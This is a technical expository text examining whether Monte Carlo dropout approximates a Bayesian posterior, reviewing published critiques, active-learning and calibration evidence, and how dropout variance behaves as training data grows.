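In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) examined those points on a problem whose exact posterior is known. They describe dropout sampling as a mainstream "free lunch" method in medical imaging, their field. Their test function was a weighted sum of ten radial basis functions (smooth bumps) centred at regularly spaced inputs. They drew the ten weights from a standard Gaussian and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to the observations. The fitted model used the same ten bumps and the correct noise level, so any mismatch with the exact posterior had to come from the method of inference.

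Switching ten weights on or off gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. None of them matched the true weights, so dropout gave the true model probability zero. The authors also measured the KL divergence from the exact posterior to each approximation, the reverse of the direction that variational inference minimises:

| Approximation | Log density at the true weights | KL from the exact posterior |
|---|---|---|
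| Single most probable setting | −∞ | ∞ |
| Dropout | −∞ | ∞ |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 15.5 | 3.2 |
| Gaussian with a simplified covariance (rank 4) | 13.9 | 4.2 |
| Gaussian with a full covariance (rank 10) | 15.1 | 0.8 |

The infinite scores are weak evidence against dropout. An ensemble of five networks would get the same scores, and so would a thousand perfect draws from the exact posterior, because each is also a finite set of points. The scores in the table are also for weights rather than forecasts. Weights very close to the true ones give nearly the same forecast, and once the forecast includes observation noise, every possible outcome has a positive density.

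Dropout still differs from sampling from the posterior because more passes only revisit the same 1,024 points, whereas more draws from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would gradually fill in the posterior. Ober (2022), in *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models*, notes that neither dropout nor deep ensembles would recover the posterior even with unlimited samples, but also describes deep ensembles as remarkably effective in practice. A method can therefore be useful without converging to the posterior.

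### Points in the wrong places

Le Folgoc and colleagues have a better argument, based on where dropout places its points. Each point is a masked copy of the one set of weights learned in training. The exact posterior in their regression has a single peak, but dropout gives 1,024 separate ones, which they call a "design artefact" unrelated to the model or the data. If a posterior did have several peaks, dropout could not move its points to them independently. It also leaves biases as single estimates, with no uncertainty.

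The formulas for linear regression in Gal's chapter show how large the mismatch can be. Suppose a model has one weight, a standard Gaussian prior, noise of variance 1, and 99 training examples, all with an input of 1 and with outputs that sum to 100. The exact posterior for the weight is a Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. At a dropout rate of 0.5, Gal's solution puts half the probability on a weight of 1 and half on 0. Its mean is 0.5 and its standard deviation is also 0.5, which is five times too large. The exact posterior density is e⁵⁰ (about 5 × 10²¹) times higher at 1 than at 0, yet dropout gives them equal probability.

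Optimising the dropout rate, as the theory requires, does not solve the problem. In this example, the standard deviation is five times too large at the default rate. Optimising the variational objective gives a rate of about 2 × 10⁻²², at which the standard deviation is practically zero. A rate of about 0.01 would give the right standard deviation.

The example exaggerates what happens in large networks, where dropping one unit usually changes the output little. But even in large networks, the way computation is distributed across units determines the spread of predictions under dropout, and that spread need not match how well the data determine the answer.

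### Masks drawn from a prior

Le Folgoc and colleagues suggest another way to read the method. Suppose each weight has a value θ and a switch z that turns it on or off. A prior on the switches, with the dropout rate as the probability of "off", favours sparse models, in which many weights are zero. Dropout sampling then uses

q(θ, z) = (a single best estimate of θ) × (the prior on z)

On this reading, dropout averages over the switches, not over different values of θ, and it uses the probabilities the switches had before any data arrived. A Bayesian would update those probabilities. In the one-weight example, if the weight is 1 when on and the prior odds are even, the data reduce the probability of "off" from 0.5 to about 10⁻²², but dropout sampling still switches the weight off in half of its passes. Le Folgoc and colleagues say a less naive approximation would fit a separate probability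 for each switch.

Gal's chapter arrives at a similar model but treats it as support for dropout. It uses a "spike and slab" prior, under which a group of weights is exactly zero with some probability and otherwise comes from a wide Gaussian. Gal derives the best approximate posterior, with some further approximations, rather than assuming its form. As in the prior, each group of weights is either zero or drawn from a Gaussian. As that Gaussian narrows, the distribution approaches dropout's two points. Gal concludes that dropout can serve as a proxy for inference under a sparse prior.

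The two accounts differ on how much fixing the probabilities matters. In Gal's solution, the probability of zero depends on the data and differs from group to group, whereas ordinary dropout uses one rate the user picks. Gal acknowledges this and says that searching over dropout rates imitates the missing step "to a certain extent". The full version is hard to run because its probabilities involve exponentials that become numerically unstable.

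Gal, Hron and Kendall offer a more practical reply in *Concrete Dropout*. They replace the on-off masks with a continuous approximation during training, so that gradient descent can learn the dropout rate together with the weights. They report better performance and better-calibrated uncertainty than with ordinary dropout. According to Gal's chapter, one term in the training objective pushes the rate towards 0.5, more strongly in larger models, while more data pushes it towards zero. The data can therefore update the rate, but all the units in a layer share it, so it cannot reflect that the data strongly support one unit and provide little evidence about its neighbour. If users keep the rate fixed, the data do not update it at all.

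### The separate problem of Gaussian dropout

*Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) is about a different method, although its title could be mistaken for a verdict on dropout sampling. Gaussian dropout multiplies weights or unit outputs by random numbers with mean 1 and variance α, and never switches units off. Setting α = p/(1 − p) gives the same amount of noise as ordinary dropout at rate p.

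Kingma, Salimans and Welling (2015), in *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick*, gave Gaussian dropout a Bayesian interpretation. To explain training with no weight decay, they needed a prior whose KL term does not depend on the learned weights. Only the log-uniform prior, with density proportional to 1/|w|, has this property. It gives equal probability to weights with sizes between 0.1 and 1, between 0.01 and 0.1, and so on for every factor of ten. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the total is infinite and the prior is "improper", meaning it is not a real probability distribution.

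An improper prior can still lead to a proper posterior if the data rule out the regions where the prior is infinite. Hron and colleagues prove that the data generally do not rule them out here. A network can usually fit the data to some degree with one weight at zero, so the likelihood stays positive in the infinitely many ranges near zero. The posterior then also has an infinite total, so the method has no proper posterior to approximate.

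Limiting the prior to a finite range of sizes does not solve this. Hron and colleagues consider a classifier with one weight and a single observation. Their formula gives a posterior mean for the weight of 1.9 if its size is limited to between 0.1 and 10, 10.7 if the range is 0.01 to 100, and 72 if it is 0.001 to 1,000. The posterior mean depends almost entirely on the cut-off. They interpret Gaussian dropout as maximising the likelihood with a penalty. This can work well, but the resulting uncertainty estimates don't have the usual Bayesian meaning.

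In *Variational Dropout via Empirical Bayes*, Kharitonov, Molchanov and Vetrov (2018) replace the log-uniform prior with a Gaussian prior on each weight. The new prior is proper, but its width is fitted to the data separately for each weight. At a fixed dropout rate, the KL term is then constant and training is exactly the same as before. When they learned a separate rate for each weight, the two priors still gave similar results. The error on CIFAR-10 was 8.08% with the log-uniform prior and 7.75% with the new one, with standard deviations of almost 0.3 points.

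Liu, Dong and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Bayesian Dropout with a Hierarchical Prior*, also use Gaussian priors, but they draw the variances from a uniform distribution between limits a and b. They get the same KL term, but their proof approximates the posterior for each variance with a single point and takes its divergence from the uniform distribution to be log(b − a). Strictly, that divergence is undefined, for the same reason as in ordinary dropout, and log(b − a) is its quasi-KL value. Their way of fixing the improper prior therefore still relies on the kind of limit that Hron and colleagues had to introduce.

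None of this affects Gal and Ghahramani's derivation, which uses a proper Gaussian prior and has a well-defined posterior.

### Objections to the name and objections to the predictions

One way to sort the objections is to ask whether correcting the fault would change the output of a dropout network.

| Objection | Effect of a correction on predictions |
|---|---|
| The KL divergence is undefined | None, because the quasi-KL divergence gives the same gradients |
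| The true model has probability zero | None needed, since nearby weights give similar forecasts |
| The log-uniform prior is improper | None for ordinary dropout, or for Gaussian dropout at a fixed rate |
| The objective does not bound the marginal likelihood | Indirect, through the choice of length-scale |
| The points are masked copies of one weight setting | Changes the mean and the spread |
| The data do not update the masks | Changes the spread |

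The first three objections concern whether the method should be called "Bayesian". The name is still in use, and Valdenegro-Toro describes each dropout pass as one sample from the approximate posterior. Under a suitable discrete prior, that description is defensible as a statement about the training objective, but it doesn't specify how close the approximation is to the true posterior.

The missing bound matters in practice because the noise constant 1/τ depends on the length-scale, so users need held-out data to set the width of the forecast.

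If the last two objections are right, dropout sampling should produce visible errors. Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested for these by fitting simple curves with a dropout network, a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network sampled with a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The dropout network's uncertainty was roughly constant across inputs, while the other two models' uncertainty rose away from the data. They conclude that the claimed equivalence between dropout and a deep Gaussian process did not hold in practice for these problems.

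The comparison does not isolate the effect of dropout, though, because the three models have different priors. The dropout network used ReLU activations, the Bayesian network used tanh, and the Gaussian process used a standard smooth covariance function, so their posteriors would differ even with exact inference. A cleaner test would compare dropout with the posterior of the same network. Even so, a user who expected dropout's uncertainty to behave like that of a typical Bayesian model would have been misled. The derivation alone does not guarantee that dropout variance will shrink as data accumulate or grow where data are missing.

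## The case for using it as a tested score, whatever its derivation

A score can be useful without being the variance of any posterior. On a pragmatic view, the derivation of dropout variance matters less than whether it helps with a particular task, such as choosing which images to label or finding predictions that are likely to be wrong. Researchers can test this on held-out data without settling whether the method is Bayesian.

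In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) proposes judging Bayesian approximations in general, not dropout specifically, by the decisions they lead to on held-out data, in tasks that depend on the behaviour of interest. Two classic defences of Bayesian reasoning give no reason to prefer one approximation to another. One derives it from axioms of rationality, and the other holds that a clever opponent can exploit anyone who departs from it. Both cover only exact inference, and by their standard every practical method for neural networks is irrational. Farquhar admits that a method may behave differently in a setting that looks very similar, so success on one task does not guarantee success on another.

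### Why the spread can carry information

Suppose dropout acts only on the last layer, where unit *i* contributes *cᵢ* to the output. The dropout variance is then

p/(1 − p) × Σ cᵢ²

For the earlier example with contributions of 1, 2, 3 and 4, this gives a variance of 30 at a dropout rate of 0.5. The variance is higher when an answer depends on a few large contributions, and especially high when they nearly cancel. At the same rate, a single contribution of 10 has a variance of 100, while contributions of 30 and −20 give the same output with a variance of 1,300.

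Dropout training discourages such fragile answers on the training examples. With squared error, the average loss over all masks is

(y − ȳ)² + dropout variance

where *y* is the true answer and *ȳ* is the mean output. Training therefore lowers the variance on the training examples along with the error. The loss puts no direct pressure on the variance for other inputs, so a high variance there can be a sign that the network is combining its units in a way that training never corrected.

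The spread also measures disagreement among many overlapping subnetworks, one for each mask. Training fits them all to the same examples, so they should mostly agree on similar inputs and may disagree on others. But they share weights and can all make the same mistake, which would not show up in the spread. These mechanisms make it plausible but not certain that dropout variance tracks the network's ignorance, whether or not dropout approximates a Bayesian posterior.

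### Ranking and scale

Some tasks depend only on how the scores rank the inputs. A team that can label only 100 more images needs to know which 100 the network is most uncertain about, and doubling every score would not change that list. Other tasks, such as drawing error bars, use the actual values of the scores.

The dropout rate shows the difference. With the weights held fixed, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 in the one-layer formula multiplies every variance by nine. The team would label the same 100 images, but error bars would become three times as wide. (In deeper networks, or after retraining at the new rate, the order can change too.)

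The scale of the scores can matter even for choosing examples. In an experiment with another kind of Bayesian network, Farquhar draws images at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(*T* × score), where the score is mutual information and *T* is a number the user sets, in this case 10,000. An image with a score of 0.0012 is then 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as one with 0.0010. If a method compressed the scores so that this gap shrank to a tenth of its size, the ratio would fall to 1.2, and the choice would be close to random. Compressed scores could still serve for ranking, because the same image would have the highest score.

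Ranking inputs by score only works if the gaps between scores are larger than the sampling error. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, describe estimates of mutual information as so noisy that many applications already choose data points partly at random. If the scores are close together and come from few dropout passes, noise could change the ranking.

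The scale of the dropout variance also affects how inputs rank by total uncertainty, which is the sum of dropout variance and noise variance. Suppose one input has a noise variance of 4 and a dropout variance of 1, and another has 2 and 2. The totals are 5 and 4, so the first input ranks as more uncertain. If a different dropout rate multiplies the dropout variances by nine, the totals become 13 and 20, and the order reverses.

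### Choosing what to label

The best-known evidence for dropout scores comes from active learning. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) compared several scores on handwritten digits, averaging the results over three runs. It used the same starting number of labelled images and the same batch size as Gal's thesis. In the table, the variation ratio is one minus the highest mean class probability. The mean standard deviation is the standard deviation of each class probability across passes, averaged over the classes.

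| Score used to choose images | Labelled images needed for 10% error | Labelled images needed for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratio | 120 | 295 |
| Mutual information | 145 | 335 |
| Predictive entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Mean standard deviation | 230 | 695 |
| None (random choice) | 255 | 835 |

Three of the scores cut the number of labels needed to reach 5% error by more than half. The plain spread of the outputs, the quantity closest to dropout variance, did little better than random choice. Mutual information, a pure measure of ignorance, did about as well as the variation ratio and predictive entropy, which mix both kinds of uncertainty.

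Gal and colleagues also applied the scores to a network without dropout sampling, which learned more slowly and ended with lower accuracy. The comparison overstates the value of the scores, because the network with dropout sampling also averaged over masks when making its test predictions. The comparison is uninformative for mutual information, since a single pass gives every image a score of zero.

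The second experiment used 900 images of skin lesions, 173 of them malignant. The variation ratio, the best score on the digits, was useless here because it gave every unlabelled image the same value, so a team that relied on the digit results would have picked the wrong score. Mutual information still found malignant examples faster than random choice did, and the network needed fewer labels to learn to tell malignant lesions from benign ones.

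*Galaxy Zoo* (Walmsley, Smith and colleagues, 2019) tests mutual information on a project in which volunteers classify galaxies by shape. The network predicted what share of volunteers would call a galaxy smooth, or would see a bar across its centre, and the paper simulated active learning with votes already cast. On the smooth question, the network needed 256 new galaxies chosen by mutual information to reach the same error as with 640 random ones, or 60% fewer. On the bar question, it needed 1,280 instead of 2,048, which the paper reports as about 35% fewer. These are the best points on the curves, and the reductions are 43% and 30% if the galaxies that the network started with are counted. Active learning did better than random choice in all four runs of each simulation, but random choice caught up after about 3,000 galaxies on the smooth question and 6,000 on the bar question.

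Part of the gain probably came from a more balanced training set. Smooth galaxies are common, so random selection filled the training set with them, while selection by mutual information added more of the rarer galaxies with visible features.

Active learning can also help for reasons unrelated to uncertainty. The chosen examples no longer represent the whole dataset, and *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* reports that correcting this bias can make neural networks worse, because the bias partly offsets overfitting. Farquhar's thesis calls active learning an ineffective way to evaluate a posterior. Someone who only wants to label fewer examples doesn't need to know why the method works, but its success at reducing labeling is weak evidence that the same score will suit another purpose.

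*Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* (2025) cites the 2017 experiments when it adopts dropout sampling for its own image classifier. A newer test is less encouraging. In *Active Learning for Optimal Experimental Design*, Nguyen and Nghiem (2026) trained a small network to predict room temperature in a simulated building and used dropout variance to choose the heating and airflow settings to try next. When the network started with two data points, this method gave a larger error than choosing settings at random on 11 of 12 measurements. With ten starting points and more freedom to change the settings, it gave a smaller error on four of six.

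The authors did not repeat their trials, and the network had only eight hidden units. At their dropout rate of 10%, about 43% of passes would leave all eight switched on. So the result may not carry over to large networks, but it shows that a dropout score can be worse than no score.

### Tests of the scale

Walmsley and colleagues also checked whether their network's probabilities matched the accuracy of its predictions. For each of 2,500 test galaxies, the network gave a probability for every possible vote count. The researchers added up these probabilities to find how many predictions should fall within a given margin of the true vote share, then counted how many did. On the bar question, for example, 2,320 predictions should have fallen within 0.20 of the truth and 2,075 did, so the probabilities overstated the count by 11.8%.

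| Question | Margin | Overestimate with one pass | Overestimate with 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | 0.02 | 49.6% | 16.5% |
| Smooth | 0.20 | 7.9% | 5.4% |
| Bar | 0.02 | 92.2% | 45.5% |
| Bar | 0.20 | 22.6% | 11.8% |

Dropout sampling made the network less overconfident at every margin, but the network was still overconfident. Some of the improvement may have come from flipping, rotating and cropping the image at random on each pass. The paper suggests that the remaining overconfidence may be partly because the dropout rate of 0.5 was chosen arbitrarily, and because switching off units is not the same as training many networks.

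The benefit also depends on how well calibrated the network already is. In the study by Prakash and colleagues, a new loss had already improved calibration, and dropout sampling then made it slightly worse.

For regression, the main evidence is *On the Importance of Strong Baselines in Bayesian Deep Learning* (Mukhoti, Stenetorp and Gal, 2018). Several papers had claimed to beat dropout on the standard benchmarks described earlier, but they compared networks trained to convergence with published results from dropout networks trained for only 40 passes through the data. Mukhoti and colleagues retrained the dropout networks for 4,000 passes on nine of the ten data sets. In a second version they also tuned the dropout rate and the noise precision τ on held-out data.

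On the energy-efficiency data, the log-likelihood rose from −1.99 to −1.72 with longer training, and to −1.21 with both longer training and tuning. On the yacht data, the same changes raised it from −1.55 to −1.38 and then to −1.25. If we take the better of the two versions, dropout had the best log-likelihood on three data sets and came second or third on the other six. Claims that newer methods had overtaken it were therefore premature in 2018.

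As with the original benchmarks, these scores don't isolate the effect of the dropout variance. Longer training and tuning also cut the error on the energy data from 1.66 to 0.54. For a Gaussian forecast whose width matches its typical error, that improvement alone would raise the log-likelihood by log(1.66/0.54), or 1.12. The actual gain was 0.78. Better predictions and a suitable noise constant could explain the whole gain, even if the dropout variance were the same for every input.

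### When the spread does not follow the error

A more direct test compares the spread with the error, case by case. *Dropout-based Active Learning for Regression* (2018) reports a clear correlation between the two for networks of reasonable size with a reasonable amount of training data, but also reports that the result varies with the architecture, the initial training examples and settings such as the dropout rate.

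Jennings, Bellinger and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting the Kinematics of the Cold Circumgalactic Medium from its Morphology*, found no significant correlation. Their network takes an image of the cold gas around a simulated galaxy and predicts how fast the gas is moving across the sky at each pixel. They trained it on 126 galaxies, each seen from many angles, and tested it on 28 others. They had tuned the dropout rate to 0.128, so an untested default does not explain the result.

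The actual errors were much larger than the dropout spread at every level of brightness. Brighter pixels also had more spread but tended to have smaller errors, so anyone who used the spread to discard doubtful velocities would have thrown away many of the better ones.

The paper argues that the spread measured something real. Bright pixels are rarer in the training data, so the network should have more epistemic uncertainty about them. But bright pixels also tend to have visible structure around them that helps the network infer the gas's motion. The paper considers most of the error aleatoric, because a flat image taken from one direction does not determine how the gas is moving.

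This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They had no independent measure of epistemic uncertainty, and they decided against training an ensemble because it would have taken about 100 times as much computation. Without such a check, one could excuse almost any failure of a dropout score by saying that the error must be aleatoric. They could test the explanation by adding training galaxies with many bright pixels and seeing whether the spread on those pixels falls. Even if they are right and the score measured epistemic uncertainty correctly, it did not show which predictions to trust.

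### Rescaling on held-out data

If the scores have the right order but the wrong size, a user can correct them after training. The simplest method multiplies every dropout standard deviation *sᵢ* by the same number *a*. For roughly Gaussian errors *eᵢ* on held-out data, the best choice is

a² = average of (eᵢ / sᵢ)²

This correction takes no retraining and almost no computation. Suppose four held-out cases have dropout standard deviations of 1, 1, 2 and 2. The table shows the correction for two possible sets of errors.

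| Dropout standard deviation | Errors in the right order | After rescaling (a = 3) | Errors in the wrong order | After rescaling (a = 4.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (two cases) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 2 (two cases) | 6 | 6 | 3 | 8.7 |

Rescaling fixes the scores completely if they rank the cases in the right order. But the average of (error / standard deviation)² is 1 in both examples, so the rescaled scores pass this overall calibration check even when the order is wrong and the cases that look safest have the largest errors. Users therefore need to check calibration and ranking separately.

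Any correction that preserves the order of the scores has this limitation, including adding the same noise constant, such as 1/τ, for every input. A more flexible correction could reverse the order wherever the held-out errors showed it to be backwards. The user would then be training a new model of the errors, with dropout variance as one of its inputs, and would need enough held-out data to do so. No correction can separate cases that have the same score, as the skin lesions did under the variation ratio.

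A useful check is to fit the total variance as *b* + *a* × (dropout variance) on held-out data. If *a* is close to zero, as it probably would be for the gas velocities, the dropout variance adds nothing to a constant error bar.

The fitted numbers also apply only to data like the held-out set. A factor fitted on familiar images may be far too small for unfamiliar ones, where users most need the warning, and testing on held-out familiar images cannot reveal this.

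## Does the variance shrink as data accumulate?

If the dropout rate is fixed, dropout variance doesn't necessarily fall as the training set grows. In the simplest network that we can solve by hand, the variance doesn't depend on the number of examples. Ian Osband raised this objection in a 2016 workshop paper, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, and Gal has since accepted it for fixed rates. In larger networks the variance usually falls with more data, but how fast it falls, and sometimes whether it falls, depends on choices unrelated to the data.

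### Copying the data set

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) states the objection as a lemma. If someone trains a dropout network, then makes a hundred copies of every training example and trains it again, the best weights and the distribution of dropout outputs stay the same.

Training minimises the average loss over examples and masks. Copying every example doesn't change that average, so each setting of the weights has the same average loss on the copied data as on the original.

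Duplicating the data does change a posterior, because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods instead of averaging them. In the two-coin example, counting a single head as ten separate tosses raises the posterior probability of the 90% coin from 0.9 to 0.9999999997.

Much the same happens with new data as with copies. Once a sample is large, its average loss is close to the average over the whole population, and ten times as many examples barely change it. The weights settle down, and the dropout variance settles at a level that need not be zero. The case therefore doesn't rest only on the lemma about copies, which Osband and colleagues themselves call somewhat contrived. One could object to that lemma that a good method should ignore copies because they contain no new information.

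The lemma also assumes that the strength of the weight decay stays fixed. Many users do this, but in the variational derivation the strength falls as 1/N. A hundred copies of the data would then weaken it a hundredfold and change the trained weights, so the lemma does not strictly apply to dropout as the theory prescribes it. Even then, the dropout variance probably wouldn't shrink much, because weaker weight decay allows larger weights, which tend to increase the variance.

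### A one-layer network

Verdoja and Kyrki (2021), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, correct and extend Osband's analysis of a network with a single layer. It has *K* units, takes no input and predicts one number. Each unit contributes *w* when it is on and nothing when it is off, without the usual rescaling. The calculation has four steps:

1. With dropout rate *p*, the output has mean *K*(1 − *p*)*w* and variance *Kp*(1 − *p*)*w*².
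2. If the training answers average *ȳ*, the expected squared distance between the output and *ȳ* is the variance plus (mean − *ȳ*)².
3. This is smallest when *w* = *ȳ* / (*K*(1 − *p*) + *p*).
4. Putting that weight back into the variance gives

dropout variance = *Kp*(1 − *p*)*ȳ*² / (*K*(1 − *p*) + *p*)²

Verdoja and Kyrki assume that training gives all the units the same weight. The assumption holds at the minimum, because equal weights have the smallest sum of squares for a given total and therefore the lowest dropout variance.

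The number of examples, *n*, does not appear in the formula. With 500 units, a dropout rate of 0.2 and an average answer of 10, the weight is about 0.025 and the variance is 0.05, whether the average comes from two examples or two million. For comparison, a Bayesian who starts with a flat prior, treating all values as equally likely, and knows that the noise has standard deviation σ would have a posterior variance of σ²/*n* for the mean:

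| Examples | Posterior variance (σ = 1) | Dropout variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| 3,200 | 0.0003 | 0.05 |

The dropout variance matches the correct variance only at 20 examples. With one example it is 20 times too small, and with 3,200 it is 160 times too large. So a fixed dropout rate can make the same network overconfident with little data and underconfident with more. A user who tunes the rate for good calibration on a small data set would have to retune it after collecting more data.

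Adding the weight decay from the variational derivation changes the denominator to (*K*(1 − *p*) + *p* + *l*²/(τ*n*))², where *l* is the length-scale and τ the noise precision. The variance then depends on the amount of data, but it rises as data accumulate. With a length-scale of 20 and a precision of 1, it is 0.012 for one example, 0.041 for ten and 0.049 for a hundred.

The variance in the formula depends instead on the layer's width, the dropout rate and the average prediction. Widening the layer from 500 to 5,000 units cuts the variance from 0.05 to 0.005. With 500 units, raising the dropout rate from 0.2 to 0.5 increases it from 0.05 to 0.2. Doubling the average prediction to 20 also increases it to 0.2, because the variance grows with the square of that prediction.

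Because the variance depends on the predicted value, an arbitrary choice of scale can change the apparent uncertainty. Suppose the network predicts a temperature of 10 °C with a dropout standard deviation of 0.22 °C. If it is trained on the same measurements in kelvins, it predicts 283 K with a standard deviation of 6.3 K, even though a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius and the measurements contain the same information.

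### Simulations and the bias term

Verdoja and Kyrki checked the formula by training 500-unit networks on 3,200 random numbers with a mean of 10. In one data set the numbers had a standard deviation of 1, and in the other it was 10. They estimated the dropout variance from a million passes:

| Dropout rate | Variance from the formula | Measured, noise 1 | Measured, noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.076 |
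| 0.5 | 0.199 | 0.214 | 0.249 |

With ten times the noise, the posterior variance would be a hundred times larger. The measured dropout variance rose by only 31% at the lower dropout rate and 16% at the higher one. Verdoja and Kyrki attribute the gaps between the formula and the measurements to sampling error, but with a million passes that error would be only about 0.1%. A more likely explanation is that the weights had not become exactly equal, since unequal weights increase the variance.

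They then trained a small network with several non-linear layers on 32,000 examples. In one test, the target outputs varied randomly around 0.5 regardless of the input. When the last layer had a bias term, a constant that dropout never switches off, training reduced all the weights to zero and stored the 0.5 in the bias, so the dropout variance disappeared. Without the bias term, the variance was the same for every input and increased with the dropout rate.

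Zero variance is close to correct after 32,000 examples, but it did not result from the number of examples, because the same solution would be best for a handful of examples that all had the same answer. Most real networks have bias terms, so the one-layer formula does not describe them exactly. However, a bias can supply only a constant, so any part of the prediction that varies with the input has to pass through the other units.

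In further tests without noise or a final bias term, the uncertainty band widened wherever the function had larger values. Verdoja and Kyrki noticed the same effect in an earlier robotics project. They expect it to be strongest when dropout comes just before the last linear layer, because later non-linear layers can dampen it. For predictions that vary widely in size, they suggest using dropout only in the inner layers.

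They conclude that the amount of training data does not affect dropout's estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Their algebra proves this for the one-layer network. Their experiments on larger networks do not test it, because they varied the dropout rate, the bias term and the function but not the number of examples.

### Learning the dropout rate

In *Concrete Dropout*, Gal and colleagues accept that a network with a fixed dropout rate can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, and that it would need weights of zero to remove the uncertainty completely. A network with zero weights can't fit the data, so training settles on a compromise. They call this a degeneracy of the model. They propose learning the rate instead, and say it should approach zero as the amount of data grows without limit.

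Learning the rate requires the term in *p* that the ordinary dropout loss leaves out. For a layer with *K* units, the full objective, up to constants, is

average negative log-likelihood + (1/*N*) × [(1 − *p*)(*l*²/2)‖M‖² − *K* × H(*p*)]

where H(*p*) = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*) is the entropy of one unit's on–off switch. The entropy is greatest at a rate of 0.5, so this term pulls the rate towards 0.5. The likelihood usually favours a lower rate, because random masks make the predictions worse. It is an average, so its size stays about the same as data accumulate, while the weight on the entropy falls as 1/*N*. With enough data, the likelihood wins.

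Applying this objective to the one-layer network shows how well the remedy can work. The figures below assume an average answer of 10, noise with standard deviation 1, 500 units and a length-scale of 1, which makes weight decay negligible:

| Examples | Learned dropout rate | Dropout variance | Posterior variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.018 | 0.0001 |
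| 100,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00001 |

The variance now falls with more data, but too slowly at first and then too far. With 1,000 examples it is about 120 times too large, and with 100,000 it is more than 20,000 times too small. The entropy of 500 switches keeps the dropout rate high until the data outweigh it, and then the rate collapses. This network is an extreme case because it uses 500 weights to estimate a single number, but it illustrates a caveat from Osband and colleagues, who say that learning the rate improves the approximation in the long run, with no guarantee about how quickly it improves or how far it is from the exact posterior.

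Gal and colleagues tested the method on data from the line *y* = 2*x* + 8, with noise of standard deviation 1. They trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on 10 to 10,000 points and repeated each experiment three times. As data accumulated, the epistemic uncertainty fell and the estimated noise approached its true value of 1. The learned dropout rates fell from near 0.5 in every layer to between 0.2 and 0.4.

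In a model with a small, fixed number of parameters, the epistemic standard deviation would fall as 1/√*n*, or about 32-fold from 10 points to 10,000. Lower dropout rates can explain little of such a fall. With the weights unchanged, cutting the rate from 0.5 to 0.2 would halve the standard deviation from a single layer, and cutting it to 0.4 would reduce it by 18%. The rest would have to come from changes in the weights. Gal and colleagues do not compare the decline with 1/√*n*, so their test supports the direction of the change but not its size. A network with more than two million weights need not follow that rule exactly, even though the line itself has only two parameters.

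On handwritten digits, the learned dropout rates again fell with more data, but unevenly across layers. In a network with three hidden layers of 512 units, they went to zero in the first two layers and changed relatively little in the later ones. In every layer except the first, the rates also rose steadily with the size of the network. Gal and colleagues interpret this as greater epistemic uncertainty in larger models. A more mechanical explanation is that the entropy term pulls the rates towards 0.5 more strongly as the number of units grows.

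Learning the dropout rate takes less computation than training a separate network for each candidate rate, but it improved predictions only modestly. On nine regression data sets, the best version ranked 2.44 on average among four methods for log-likelihood, against 2.56 for ordinary dropout. On a benchmark for labeling every pixel of a road scene, the overlap with the correct labels rose from 67.2% to 67.4%, and calibration also improved.

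### Measurements on larger networks

The formula for one layer doesn't determine how the variance behaves in a deep network, where more data can change how much the output depends on each unit. A network trained on few examples may depend on a handful of units that happen to fit them. Training on more examples may spread that dependence across many units, and the outputs then vary less from mask to mask even at a fixed dropout rate.

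In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested this by training ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 training images, with dropout rates fixed at 0.2 or 0.5. They measured epistemic uncertainty as mutual information, averaged over a fixed set of test images and over ten runs for each amount of data.

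In most of these experiments, epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, roughly following a power law: it was proportional to the number of examples raised to a negative power. The researchers also found power laws when they used nine increasingly large subsets of ImageNet-32, a collection of small images in many categories. So the claim that dropout uncertainty never responds to the amount of data is false for networks of this kind.

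The result reversed when Rosso and colleagues trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a procedure that looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss. With dropout at a rate of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, epistemic uncertainty rose as they added training images. They suggest that the procedure led to regions of the weight space that contain more varied functions. That may be correct, but the direction of the trend still depended on the optimiser. Someone who took the dropout score as a measure of missing data would have concluded that more data was missing after the training set grew.

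Where the uncertainty fell, the size of the fall is hard to interpret. The CIFAR experiments cover only a fourfold range of data, and each power law is fitted to only four points. By default, the ResNets trained for 400 passes through their data, so a network with four times as many images would take four times as many training steps at the same batch size. The extra training could explain part of the decline. In some experiments the aleatoric uncertainty fell too, although by definition more data should not reduce it. Rosso and colleagues cite other work in which the epistemic and aleatoric estimates tend to move together in image classification.

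Because of the softmax, a classifier's epistemic uncertainty can fall sharply with no change in the variability that dropout causes inside the network. Suppose a two-class network's raw score is −1 on one pass and 1 on another. The mutual information is 0.111 nats. If further training shifts the scores to 4 and 6, their spread is the same, but the mutual information falls to 0.003 because both passes now give probabilities above 98%. This may be the correct result for the predicted class, since both passes agree. But longer training can also increase confidence, and then the fall would be little guide to the amount of data. A network that predicts a number has no softmax, so the remaining variability still shows in its predictions.

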